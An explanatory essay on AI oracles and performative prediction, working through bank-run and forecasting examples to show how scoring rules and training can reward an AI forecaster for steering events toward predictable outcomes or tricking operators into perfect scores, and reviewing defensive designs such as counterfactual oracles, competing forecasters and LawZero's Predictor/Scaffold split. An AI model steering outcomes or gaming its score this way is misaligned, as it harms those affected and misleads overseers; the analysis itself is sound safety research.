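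### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo also shows by example that forecasts can come as close as anyone likes to passing every continuous test and still be as inaccurate as possible by another measure. A forecaster publishes the probability p that an event will happen. The event's actual probability then becomes p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Reactions to forecasts are therefore tiny, but they always make the forecast wrong by one percentage point.

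The measure is the squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Published probability | Probability that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 50% or very slightly more, equally often | 50% on average | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

No single forecast is correct, but the mixture in the fourth row passes the tests. However, its squared error is almost the highest of any forecast the forecaster could publish. The event happens half the time and the forecast is always about 50%, so a reader learns nothing from it about whether the event will happen this time. Publishing 0% would reduce the squared error to one twenty-fifth of that, even though 0% is never the right probability.

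Checking the forecaster's record would not reveal the problem. For events that either happen or don't, Perdomo proves that when forecasts pass suitable tests, no other rule in the comparison would have had a noticeably lower squared error on the outcomes that followed. If the forecaster published 50% and the event happened half the time, an auditor would agree that 50% was the best forecast. The auditor couldn't tell from those outcomes that the event would hardly ever have happened if the forecaster had published 0%.

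Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to do more than match outcomes, and should use the forecasts' influence to steer them. The example supports this less well than it seems to, because publishing 0% gets rid of the variation in outcomes rather than explaining it any better than publishing 50% does. It makes the event so rare that almost any confident denial will look accurate. Publishing 0% is much better than publishing 50% if the event is a bank run, but much worse if it is a patient's recovery. The squared error is 0.01 both for a forecast of 0%, after which the event happens once in a hundred cases, and for a forecast of 100%, after which it happens ninety-nine times in a hundred.

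## Would an AI rewarded for accuracy publish a correct forecast, and which one?

A human forecaster in Perdomo's example would probably care whether the event became almost impossible or almost certain. An AI system trained only to keep its squared error low might treat both outcomes as equally good, and it might learn to publish whichever forecasts make events easiest to predict.

This possibility matters most for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe oracles as one proposed way to make AI useful and relatively safe, since an oracle would make forecasts without pursuing goals of its own. But if people believe an oracle's forecasts, the forecasts affect what happens, and training may reward the oracle for some of those effects.

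### Do people act on AI forecasts yet?

AI forecasters have recently become about as good as the best human ones. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from the institute's own test of AI systems against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in this comparison come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in human forecasting. Professional forecasters still lead individual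 AI systems on another leaderboard, FutureEval, according to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*.

Forecasts affect events only if people act on them. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on markets, because some of his customers use it when they trade. Mantic has also worked for the British government. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publicly lists probabilities from Mantic and two other companies next to those of human experts.

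The impact could grow quickly if one forecast reached many people at once. In February 2026 a little-known research firm, Citrini, published a fictional account of a 2028 economic crisis caused by AI. Gouws (2026) reports in *Technology is rain* that it had tens of millions of views before the stock market next opened, and that a fund of software shares fell 5% that day. Prices then slowly recovered. The essay was a scenario rather than an AI forecast, and other news may have contributed to the fall. But an oracle with a strong record could presumably move prices at least as much as a little-known firm.

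Several AI systems could also have the effect of a single forecaster if they give the same answers. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a study in which Andrew Lo's team asked seven language models to judge a share in 64 scenarios with different prices, analysts' opinions and other details. The more capable the model, the less its judgement changed between scenarios. If many investors consult models like these, they will tend to buy and sell the same shares, much as if they had all read the same forecast.

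### What does a scoring rule reward?

A *proper scoring rule* is a reward for probability forecasts that is highest on average for reporting one's true belief, provided the report does not affect the event. The best-known example is the *quadratic rule*. If a forecaster reports probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

1 − 2(y − p)².

This is the squared error turned upside down, so that a perfect forecast scores 1. If the event's true probability is q, the average score works out as

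1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The middle term is a penalty for unpredictability, which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. If the forecaster can't affect q, he can reduce only the inaccuracy penalty, so he should report p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, reporting 70% scores 0.58 on average and reporting 90% scores 0.50.

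If the report does affect the event, q becomes a function of the report, q = f(p), where f is the reaction function for probabilities. The forecaster can then reduce both penalties, and what reduces one may increase the other. The *score-maximising report* is the one with the highest average score once its own effect on the event is counted. (The literature calls it "performatively optimal".)

Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6), so each percentage point added to the published forecast adds a quarter of a point to the true probability. The only correct forecast is 60%.

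| Report | True probability that follows | Penalty for unpredictability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.480 | 0 | 0.5200 |
| **65%** | **61.25%** | **0.475** | **0.003** | **0.5225** |
| 70% | 62.5% | 0.469 | 0.011 | 0.5200 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.420 | 0.180 | 0.4000 |

The best-scoring report is 65%, although the event then has only a 61.25% chance of happening. Exaggerating makes the event slightly more likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves the forecaster's score by more than the small inaccuracy lowers it. The net gain is only 0.0025, so a person would have little reason to exaggerate, but an AI system trained on millions of forecasts might learn to do so even for a small gain.

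With a little calculus, we can find the error in the best-scoring report for any smooth reaction. If s is the slope of f at that report, and the report isn't 0% or 100%, then

p − f(p) = s(p − 0.5).

In the example, the error of 3.75 points is a quarter of the 15 points between the 65% report and 50%. The error is zero only if the slope s is zero, meaning that small changes in the report don't affect the probability, or if the report is exactly 50%. If people react against the forecast, s is negative and the forecaster understates the probability instead. With a slope of −0.25 and the same correct forecast of 60%, his best report is about 58.3%, and the true probability is 60.4%.

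Other scoring rules have the same defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one that makes honesty the only best policy when reports don't affect the outcome), there is a reaction for which exactly one forecast is correct, but that forecast doesn't get the best score. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never correct, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds that classical proper rules generally have this defect even in a setting designed to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

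The formula also limits the error under the quadratic rule. Since no report is more than 50 points from 50%, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f, or 12.5 points if that slope is 0.25. The error reaches this limit if the slope is 0.25 and the only correct forecast is 83.3%. The best-scoring report is then 100%, but the true probability is 87.5%.

Developers usually train language models on the *logarithmic rule*, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for false certainty is unlimited under this rule, and for a slope of 0.25 the error is at most about 5.6 points. This is a large improvement at the extremes but a small one in the middle of the range. In the example with a correct forecast of 60%, the best report is still about 64.6%.

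### What would it publish about the bank?

These distortions are small because the reaction is mild and only one forecast is correct. A more worrying case is the newspaper and bank example in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct probabilities of a run. The scores below are calculated from the paper's function and are not results it reports.

| Published probability of a run | Probability that follows | Average quadratic score |
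|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (correct) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% (correct) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (correct) | 90% | 0.820 |
| **100%** | **94.6%** | **0.892** |

If the AI had to publish one of the three correct forecasts, it would never choose 60%, because a run is hardest to predict there. The quadratic rule scores 10% and 90% equally, since survival at 10% is exactly as predictable as a run at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that a correct forecast lying between other correct forecasts never has the highest score among them. An AI rewarded for accuracy therefore tends towards extreme forecasts.

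But the AI doesn't have to publish a correct forecast, and it scores highest by reporting that a run is certain. That report makes a run 94.6% likely, so it is wrong by 5.4 percentage points. Among forecasts that favor survival, the highest-scoring is about 3%, which leaves an 8.2% chance of a run. The AI would therefore publish 100%, because in this town a forecast can bring a run slightly closer to certainty than it can bring survival. If a report of 0% had left only a 2% chance of a run, it would have scored 0.96. The AI would then have published 0%, and the bank would very likely have survived.

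The logarithmic rule would stop the AI from claiming certainty but would not save the bank. The best-scoring report would be about a 97% chance of a run, and a run would then follow with a probability of about 94%.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can in principle find a proper scoring rule whose best-scoring report is as close to the truth as the designer likes. Their rules make the penalty for a given misreport grow exponentially with the reported probability, so unless the misreport is tiny, the AI always loses more from the penalty than it gains by steering the outcome.

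The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. Suppose the slope is at most 0.25 and the designer wants an error of at most 1 percentage point. With an exponential rule, a given misreport lowers the expected reward about 65 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about six billion times as much at 95% as at 5%. Nobody could pay a human forecaster this way, and an AI trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes were low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has a similar problem.

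Such a rule would also favor some correct forecasts over others. If the penalties grow with the reported probability of a run, the AI scores best near the highest correct forecast, 90%. If they grow as that probability falls, it scores best near 10%.

A designer who doesn't want bank runs could exploit this, or add a bonus to the quadratic score whenever the bank survives. The rule would still be proper, because a report that doesn't affect the bank doesn't affect the bonus either. With a bonus of 2, the AI's best report would be about 2%, and the chance of a run would be about 8%. This is better than publishing 100%, but the forecast is still wrong, and the AI now has an explicit reward for keeping the bank open. The designer also has to decide which outcome is good, which is hard for most questions people would ask an oracle.

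With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. Suppose the newspaper forecasts the chances of no run, a small run and a full run. Some different forecasts earn the same average score when they are honest. If the AI shifts its report slightly from an honest forecast towards another with the same average score, the misreport itself lowers its score very little. But people may react to the shift in a way that makes the outcome easier to predict, so that the average score is higher. For any proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a reaction that rewards misreporting in this way.

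This theorem shows that some error must remain, but the error in its proof is small when reactions are weak. The distance between the reported and true probabilities is then about 0.013 times the slope, or about a tenth of a percentage point for a slope of 0.1. The theorem leaves open whether some practical rule could come close to this small an error for most questions.

To measure the errors under the quadratic rule, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. They dropped 52 cases in which their program took more than two minutes, and computed the best-scoring report in the other 948. The average distance between the report and the truth was 0.10, about the same as when a report is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. In half of the cases the distance was below 0.08.

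I would not treat 0.10 as an estimate for real forecasts, because the random reactions were all linear and strong, with an average slope of about 0.56 according to the line the researchers fitted to their results. In the experiment with invented polls, the average slope was about 0.14, although that was for support rather than probabilities. The simulation still shows that large errors don't require a specially contrived reaction.

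### Does training reward steering?

So far we have assumed that the AI maximizes its score, taking into account its own effect on the event. Whether real training produces such an AI depends on how the training uses the scores. Suppose a newspaper trains its oracle on live forecasts as follows.

1. The oracle publishes a probability p.
2. The event happens or it doesn't, which fixes y.
3. The training program works out how the score would have changed if p had been slightly different and y had been the same.
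4. It adjusts the oracle in the direction that would have raised the score.

Step 3 ignores that a different p might have led to a different y. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, because the calculation stops before it reaches the report's effect on the world. Under the quadratic rule, the average adjustment is proportional to f(p) − p, so it is zero only when the forecast is correct. In the example with one correct forecast, this oracle settles at 60% instead of 65%. In the bank example, it drifts to 10% or 90%, depending on which side of 60% it starts. If it starts at 100%, it falls to 90%, because runs happen slightly less often than it predicts.

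The newspaper could instead let the oracle try various reports and reinforce those that score well, a common form of *reinforcement learning*. If the oracle tries 90% and 100% on many similar banks, the first scores 0.82 on average and the second 0.892, so the oracle learns to report 100%. The scoring rule and the banks are the same as before, but unlike the stop-gradient method, this one takes the report's effect into account.

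Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend looking beyond scoring rules to procedures that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. One is to replace each forecast with the probability that followed it, like the forecaster who publishes last year's price. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a similar cycle in machine learning, where a company trains a model, people react to it, and the company has to retrain it on the changed data. If a procedure like this settles, it settles on a correct forecast. When there are several correct forecasts, the one it reaches depends on things like the starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market also arrives near a correct forecast if each trader is small, since no single trader can gain much by moving the outcome.

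Forecasting companies can avoid the issue during training by asking about past events. The Hindustan Times explains that they can give an AI only the data available before the event and see how changing its instructions would have altered its forecast. The AI can't affect an event that is already over, so f is flat and even reinforcement learning rewards only accuracy.

Steering could still be rewarded if the company chooses between systems by their records on live questions. Suppose it trains 20 oracles with stop-gradients, lets each one advise a different group of towns, and keeps the one with the best score. An oracle that happens to exaggerate in the right direction may win, even though training rewarded none of the 20 for steering. Oesterheld and colleagues make this point about automated searches for better learning algorithms, which can favour algorithms that take their own effect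 on the world into account.

### Could it learn to steer without being rewarded for it?

Even if an AI's training on past events is perfectly clean, we can't tell from the training data whether it has learned to predict what will happen or to publish whatever will get the best score. Both goals lead to the same answer in every past case, because the forecast had no effect. The difference appears only when people start to act on the AI's forecasts.

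In an essay, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its forecast when choosing it, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. They think a fully consequence-blind oracle would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to structure training to make one more likely. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways steering could arise without being directly trained. A system might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, or it might learn from historical data and then operate in a world it knows it can influence.

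However, if steering outcomes never raised the system's score during training, there is no obvious reason for the system to do it. Searching for the forecast with the best effects is also more complicated than predicting, so training on past events would seem to favour plain prediction.

I find this reply only partly convincing, because an oracle that ignores its influence will also make mistakes. If it would privately forecast a 30% chance of a run and publishes that figure, the true chance is 24.6%. Its users will want it to allow for their reaction, and a capable system may identify the need for this by itself. To do so, it has to work out f, and from f it can calculate that 10% and 90% would both be correct forecasts and choose between them.

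Even a consequence-blind oracle may publish a self-fulfilling forecast. Rubi and Johannes imagine an oracle whose model of the world includes an accurate AI that will publish a forecast about the bank, which depositors will read. The oracle doesn't recognize that AI as itself, so it has to predict what the AI will publish. The only consistent predictions are forecasts that remain correct after depositors react to them. The oracle might then publish 90% only because its reasoning reached that answer first. The bank would be in just as much trouble as if the oracle had chosen a run because runs are easy to predict.

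Today's AI systems may not know f well enough to do much deliberate steering. To steer, an AI has to predict what would happen if it published one number or another, which is a conditional forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually. A system could still learn a rule of thumb, such as that confident forecasts tend to come true, without modelling anybody's reaction in detail.

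An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could train a language model to forecast events it can't affect, then tell it that depositors at an imaginary bank will read its forecast and react according to f, and see whether it publishes 10%, 90%, 100% or something else. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on language models from 2025 or 2026, so the claim that accurate AI forecasters will steer rests on mathematics and on arguments about how training generalizes.

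An oracle that cares about its total score over many questions may have a second reason to bring about the run. Suppose the newspaper asks every week whether the bank will suffer a run. As long as the bank survives, the oracle faces the same uncertain question each week. But a bank that has failed can't suffer another run, so if the newspaper keeps asking, the oracle can answer 0% every week and score a perfect 1. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce oracles that consider each forecast separately, but they don't think anyone can count on it.

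They also fear that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under an AI's control. That outcome is far more extreme than a bank run. An oracle that publishes one probability can change the world only as far as its readers' reactions allow, and in the bank example it can't even make a run certain. The fear makes more sense for an oracle that answers many important questions, plans ahead, and has readers who do almost anything its answers suggest.

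### Is choosing a forecast an act?

Rubi and Johannes imagine an oracle so trusted that share prices would rise if it predicted a rise and fall if it predicted a fall. We would like it to choose whichever forecast is better for humanity. But then it has to judge what is better, and one reason for building an oracle instead of an AI that acts in the world was to avoid relying on that judgement.

When only one forecast would be correct, it is reasonable to say that an oracle just reports the truth, and that its report is no more an act than a thermometer reading is. But when 10% and 90% would both be correct, the facts about the bank don't determine which one the oracle publishes, so something else has to. If a newspaper editor knew that either figure would be correct and printed 90% to get a better story, nobody would accept the figure's accuracy as an excuse.

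However, an oracle may arrive at its forecast by accident. A stop-gradient oracle that started training at 65% publishes 90% because of where it started. Its forecast does as much damage as the editor's, but the oracle did not select it for its effects. We can test whether an oracle selects forecasts for their effects by changing the effects and seeing whether its forecast changes. Suppose the central bank offers help that matters only if the published probability is close to zero, so that a report of 0% now leaves a 2% chance of a run. The correct forecasts are still 10%, 60% and 90%. An oracle that maximizes its score switches from 100% to 0%, because survival after a report of 0% is now more likely than a run after a report of 100%. The stop-gradient oracle stays at 90%, because the help does not change the chance of a run when the published forecast is near 90%.

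By this test, the claim that choosing among correct forecasts is an act holds for a score-maximising oracle, even though it only prints a number. It adjusts its forecasts to get the outcome that suits it, as an investor or a politician might. The claim is too strong for an oracle that settles on a forecast by accident. In that case, whoever decides to publish the forecast makes the choice, if they know a different one would also have come true.

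## Can an AI forecaster be designed so that it has no choice among correct forecasts?

Some designs try to remove an AI forecaster's reason to prefer one correct forecast to another. Others let the AI predict but leave the choice of forecast to someone or something else.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which learns only from answers that nobody has read. It works as follows.

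1. Somebody asks a question, and the oracle writes down an answer.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone may read it. One time in ten, say, the answer stays hidden until the event is over.
3. If the answer stayed hidden, the trainers score it against what happened and adjust the oracle.
4. If people read the answer, they can act on it as they like, but the trainers ignore it.

The oracle has to write its answer before the draw that determines whether the answer is published or hidden, so it can't prepare one answer for the trainers and another for the public. A hidden answer can't affect the event, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty. The oracle would gain nothing by causing a bank run, since only a published answer could cause one, and published answers aren't scored. Its single best answer is the probability of a run if depositors hear nothing from it.

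That answer is a private forecast, but nine times out of ten the public reads it. On the river road, the oracle would learn to answer 20, which becomes wrong once drivers read it and react. The design removes the oracle's reason to steer the outcome, but it also gives up the kind of forecast the 1954 proofs showed was possible, one that allows for its own effect.

A numerical example shows the benefits and drawbacks of this design. Suppose an oracle must forecast a number between −5 and 5 with the smallest possible squared error. Forecasts of −2 and 4 are both correct on average, but outcomes vary far more after a forecast of 4. Outcomes don't vary at all after forecasts below about −2.5. Suppose also that publishing exactly 2.5 tricks the operators into recording a perfect score.

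| How the oracle learns | Forecast it settles on | Average outcome if people read it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the average of past outcomes | 4 or −5 | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Tries the 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| Tries all 101 values with one decimal place and keeps the best | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Learns only from hidden answers | 1 | 2 | 2 |

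An oracle that averages past outcomes ignores its own influence. The fixed point at −2 is unstable, so if the oracle starts above it, as it does about 70% of the time, its forecasts drift up to 4. Otherwise they drift down to −5, the lowest forecast allowed. An oracle that tries whole numbers is much more accurate, but it is equally likely to settle on −2, which is correct, or on −3, which is wrong by 1 but perfectly predictable. If it has a finer list of numbers to try, it finds the trick. A short list of permitted answers therefore protects the operators only if the trick isn't on it. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from the trick, because the trick works only on people who read the answer, but the forecast they read is too low by 1.

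Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what the person asking believes. The answer describes what would happen if she never learned it, but she learns it by reading it, and she knew when she asked that she would.

This objection is a good one if readers want to know what will happen now. It matters less when they can't affect the event, or when the reaction is weak. In the bank example from the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct probabilities of a run. If the chance of a run is 30% when depositors hear nothing, the counterfactual oracle publishes 30% and the chance falls to 24.6%. Sometimes, though, readers need to know what would happen without the answer. A central bank that is deciding whether to lend to a struggling bank wants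 the chance of a run if nobody steps in, and a doctor wants a patient's risk without treatment. Both intend to change the outcome, and they can use the answer to judge whether doing so is worth the trouble.

Keeping answers hidden is also hard in practice. Rubi and Johannes point out that learning from only a few answers is slow and expensive, and that people who don't get to see an answer will be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again. If they act on the second answer, the oracle has influenced the world in which the trainers score the first.

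Using several oracles can bring back the choice among correct forecasts, even if everyone obeys the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each have a counterfactual oracle and ask about the same prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. Suppose two newspapers use such oracles to make the bank forecast, and depositors react to whichever forecast they can see. As each oracle responds to the other's latest forecast, the forecasts follow the same path as one newspaper's repeated corrections. They match only at 10%, 60% or 90%, the same three correct forecasts as before.

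Trainers could ask about a world where oracles are impossible, but they have no data from such a world, and it might be too unlike ours to be informative. Rubi and Johannes also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if a much simpler program had answered in its place. The oracle should answer 47.6% if that program always outputs 50%, and 82.1% if it always outputs 80%. Each case has one right answer, but whoever picks the program mostly decides whether the forecast favours survival or a run.

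### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives another way to remove the reward for steering. It suits cases where one person or institution decides how to respond. For example, a hospital might give extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster that wants the best score reports exactly 70%, because the patient then gets no extra care and probably dies, as forecast.

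The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action. A single forecaster can still cheat by claiming that the patient is even more likely to die with extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, and nobody tests the false claim. So Hudson has two or more forecasters make both predictions, and scores each one by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome raises every forecaster's accuracy equally, so it gives none of them an advantage. A forecaster can beat its rivals only by being more accurate about the outcome of the action the hospital takes.

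Hudson proves that if the forecasters all have the same information, honest forecasts are then an equilibrium and the hospital takes its preferred action in every equilibrium. In experiments with eight invented actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition became better at predicting the actions they steered the user towards and worse at predicting actions in general. This did not happen to models trained with competition, and their users ended up better off.

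The method helps less with a bank run, because thousands of depositors decide separately. A forecaster could truthfully say that the bank will fail if most depositors withdraw their money and survive if they don't, but a depositor who reads this still doesn't know what the others will do.

### Separating the prediction from the selection

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others at an organisation called LawZero are pursuing the *Scientist AI* programme, which divides the work between two parts of a system. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as an AI with no goals and no memory that estimates how probable statements are. One use would be to check other AI systems by estimating whether an action they propose is likely to cause harm.

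Such an AI still has to allow for the effects of its own forecasts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training it only on questions that ask how likely the event would be if the AI answered q, even though it may actually answer something else. The trainers ask this for many values of q. For the bank, the right reply is 24.6% when q is 30%, 10% when q is 10%, and 90% when q is 90%.

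Each of these questions covers one value of the reaction function and has exactly one right answer, even though three different forecasts would be correct if published. The AI can therefore know everything about its influence on the bank without having to choose how to use it.

Something still has to choose which forecast to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives this choice to a program called the *Scaffold*, which is separate from the *Predictor* that estimates probabilities. The Scaffold looks for a forecast q such that the Predictor, when told that the Scaffold will release q, also estimates the probability as q. This is the condition R(P) = P, with the Predictor's estimate of R in place of R. If several forecasts meet the condition, the Scaffold selects one using explicit criteria that people can audit. If none does,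 it can release one that comes as close as possible to meeting it. The Scaffold can also stay silent, and does so if releasing the forecast would raise the risk of some specified harm too much compared with staying silent.

The forecast that the Scaffold releases depends on the criteria for choosing among consistent forecasts. One criterion Bengio and colleagues allow is to prefer the safer forecast, so for the bank the Scaffold would release 10%. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could instead ignore consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits the least about the future. They don't say exactly what this means, but if that is the probability nearest to 50%, the Scaffold would release 60%, and a run would be six times as likely as under the safer rule.

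The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training may reward it for what happens after the Scaffold releases a forecast. This rules out reinforcement learning on live forecasts and choosing between versions by how well their live forecasts turn out. People can later add the outcomes of its forecasts, as ordinary observations, to the data for a new round of training.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the benefit they hope for with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual probability, so any forecast in this range is correct. A scheming forecaster could steer the marker towards position 10 without ever making a false forecast, by publishing 75% when the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% when it is to the right.

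Their remedy is a symmetry condition. Nothing in the data distinguishes left from right in this example, so if the Predictor gives a 75% chance of moving right at position 5, it must give a 75% chance of moving left at position −5. A forecaster that steers the marker towards 10 breaks this condition because it pushes right from both positions, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster that steers the marker towards 0 satisfies it. The condition protects against steering only where a real symmetry exists, and it is hard to see what symmetry would connect a bank's survival with its failure.

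Learning the reaction function at all is a more practical difficulty. A newspaper that has published 10% every week has no record of what depositors do when they read 90%. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such questions accurately as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This would presumably teach the Predictor that forecasts can be self-fulfilling, but not how nervous a particular bank's depositors are.

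### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig offers the Scaffold a rule that doesn't require anybody to judge which outcome is better. He accepts that oracles influence people, since people consult them to act on the answers, but he wants to remove the oracle's choice among forecasts. He therefore has the oracle report a set of probabilities, such as 10% to 30%, and specifies in advance which set it must report.

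The reported set is C, and f(C) is the probability of the event once people have read C. The empty set, ∅, stands for a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the *baseline*, the probability of the event when the oracle gives no information.

Requiring only that f(C) lie in C, so that the answer is still true after people read it, leaves the oracle with a choice. "Anything from 0% to 100%" always passes this test. For the bank, 10% alone and 90% alone also pass, and they don't overlap, so no smallest answer exists. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. A depositor who reads "10% to 30%" may settle on 25% and act on that.

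Heitzig therefore requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

We can check this by working out the probability that would result if readers acted on each part C′ of the answer C that they might adopt, including all of C and the empty set. The set of these probabilities must equal C. Then no reading of the answer can make it false, and every probability in the answer would result from some reading.

Many sets can meet this condition, but one is always the smallest. Write F(C) for the right-hand side of the equation. Enlarging C gives it more parts, so F(C) can only grow or stay the same. The *Knaster–Tarski theorem* guarantees a smallest fixed point for any such function on a *complete lattice*, an ordered collection in which every group of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sets of probabilities form a complete lattice, with unions as the least upper bounds and intersections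 as the greatest lower bounds.

1. Call a set closed under reactions if F(C) ⊆ C. The set of all probabilities is one example.
2. Let M be the overlap of all such sets. Since M is inside each of them, F(M) is inside each of them too, and so F(M) ⊆ M.
3. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is itself closed under reactions. M is inside every such set, so M ⊆ F(M).
4. Therefore F(M) = M. Every other fixed point is also closed under reactions, so it contains M.

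The oracle reports M. This rule doesn't require f to be continuous, so it works even where no single forecast is correct. It also works for vote shares as well as probabilities. In the earlier election example, candidate A gets 45% of the vote if the published forecast is above 50%, and 55% otherwise. Suppose A gets 52% if the pollster is silent, and voters who read several figures react to their average. We start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly. Silence leads to 52, a report of 52 leads to 45, and a report of 45 leads to 55. No combination of these figures leads to a new one, so the oracle reports "45, 52 or 55". The average of these is just above 50, so A gets 45%, which is one of the reported figures.

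Building the set this way can take a lot of work, because a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets. After five steps there may be 65,536 figures. The process may also never finish, and then the oracle has to add the values the figures approach. Heitzig therefore considers simpler versions in which the answer must be an interval.

### What the rule says about the bank

Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the probability that follows, that this probability changes continuously with the forecast, and that people who read a range never react more extremely than they would to some single figure within it. Heitzig proves that the smallest consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the correct forecast that the oracle would reach if it started at the baseline and repeatedly replaced its forecast with the probability that follows.

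If depositors react to the middle of a range, the bank's reaction function meets these conditions at every relevant point. If the chance of a run would be 30% without a forecast, repeated correction moves the forecast from 30% down to 10%, so the oracle reports a range of 10% to 30%. If the chance would be 70%, correction moves the forecast up to 90%, and the oracle reports 70% to 90%.

| Chance of a run if the oracle is silent | Interval it reports | Chance of a run after depositors read it |
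|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% to 30% | about 16% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% | about 29% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% | about 78% |
| 70% | 70% to 90% | about 82% |

All of these reports are true, but publishing them changes the probability of a run. When the baseline is 70%, the report makes a run 12 points more likely than if nothing were published. A forecast of 10% would also have been correct, and would have made the bank fairly safe. Heitzig thinks it is right to leave such forecasts out, because someone who starts at the baseline and keeps correcting would never arrive at them. This explains why the rule omits them, but it gives depositors little reason to want them omitted.

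In his own example, investors and staff read the oracle's forecast of whether a start-up will succeed, and they invest more and work harder if it is good. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct, and the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no forecast. A vague answer unsettles the founder and moves the chance back towards 40%. The smallest consistent set is everything from 10% to about 26%, together with some scattered values up to 40%. It excludes 80% and 90% because repeated correction from 40% leads down to 10%.

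Heitzig offers a second rule for people who find this unfair. The oracle reports the smallest consistent set that contains the baseline and every correct single forecast, which here is the interval from 10% to 90%. By his formulas, the company's chance of success is about 41% after this report, compared with about 22% after the smaller set. If the oracle had published 90% instead, the chance would have been 90%.

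The rule can also give a vague answer when only one forecast is correct. Every consistent set has to contain the baseline, because readers might ignore the answer. On the river road, 20 drivers come if the traffic service publishes nothing, and 50 is the only correct forecast. If drivers react to the middle of a range, the smallest consistent interval is 20 to 80. Publishing that interval would bring 50 drivers, but it would be much less informative than a forecast of 50. Where only one forecast is correct, it seems better to publish it and use sets only where they are needed.

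### Does any discretion remain?

Heitzig correctly claims that his rule leaves the oracle nothing to select, because the set follows by calculation from the reaction function, the baseline and the permitted form of answer. But people have to choose those first, and for the start-up the choice between his two rules changes the chance of success from 22% to 41%. He calls this choice "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which rule is better.

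The baseline depends on what counts as silence. Silence might mean that the newspaper prints its usual edition without mentioning the bank, or that it announces that its oracle has declined to say whether the bank is safe, which would frighten many depositors. If the baseline is 30% in the first case and 70% in the second, a designer who chooses between them also chooses whether the oracle reports 10% to 30% or 70% to 90%.

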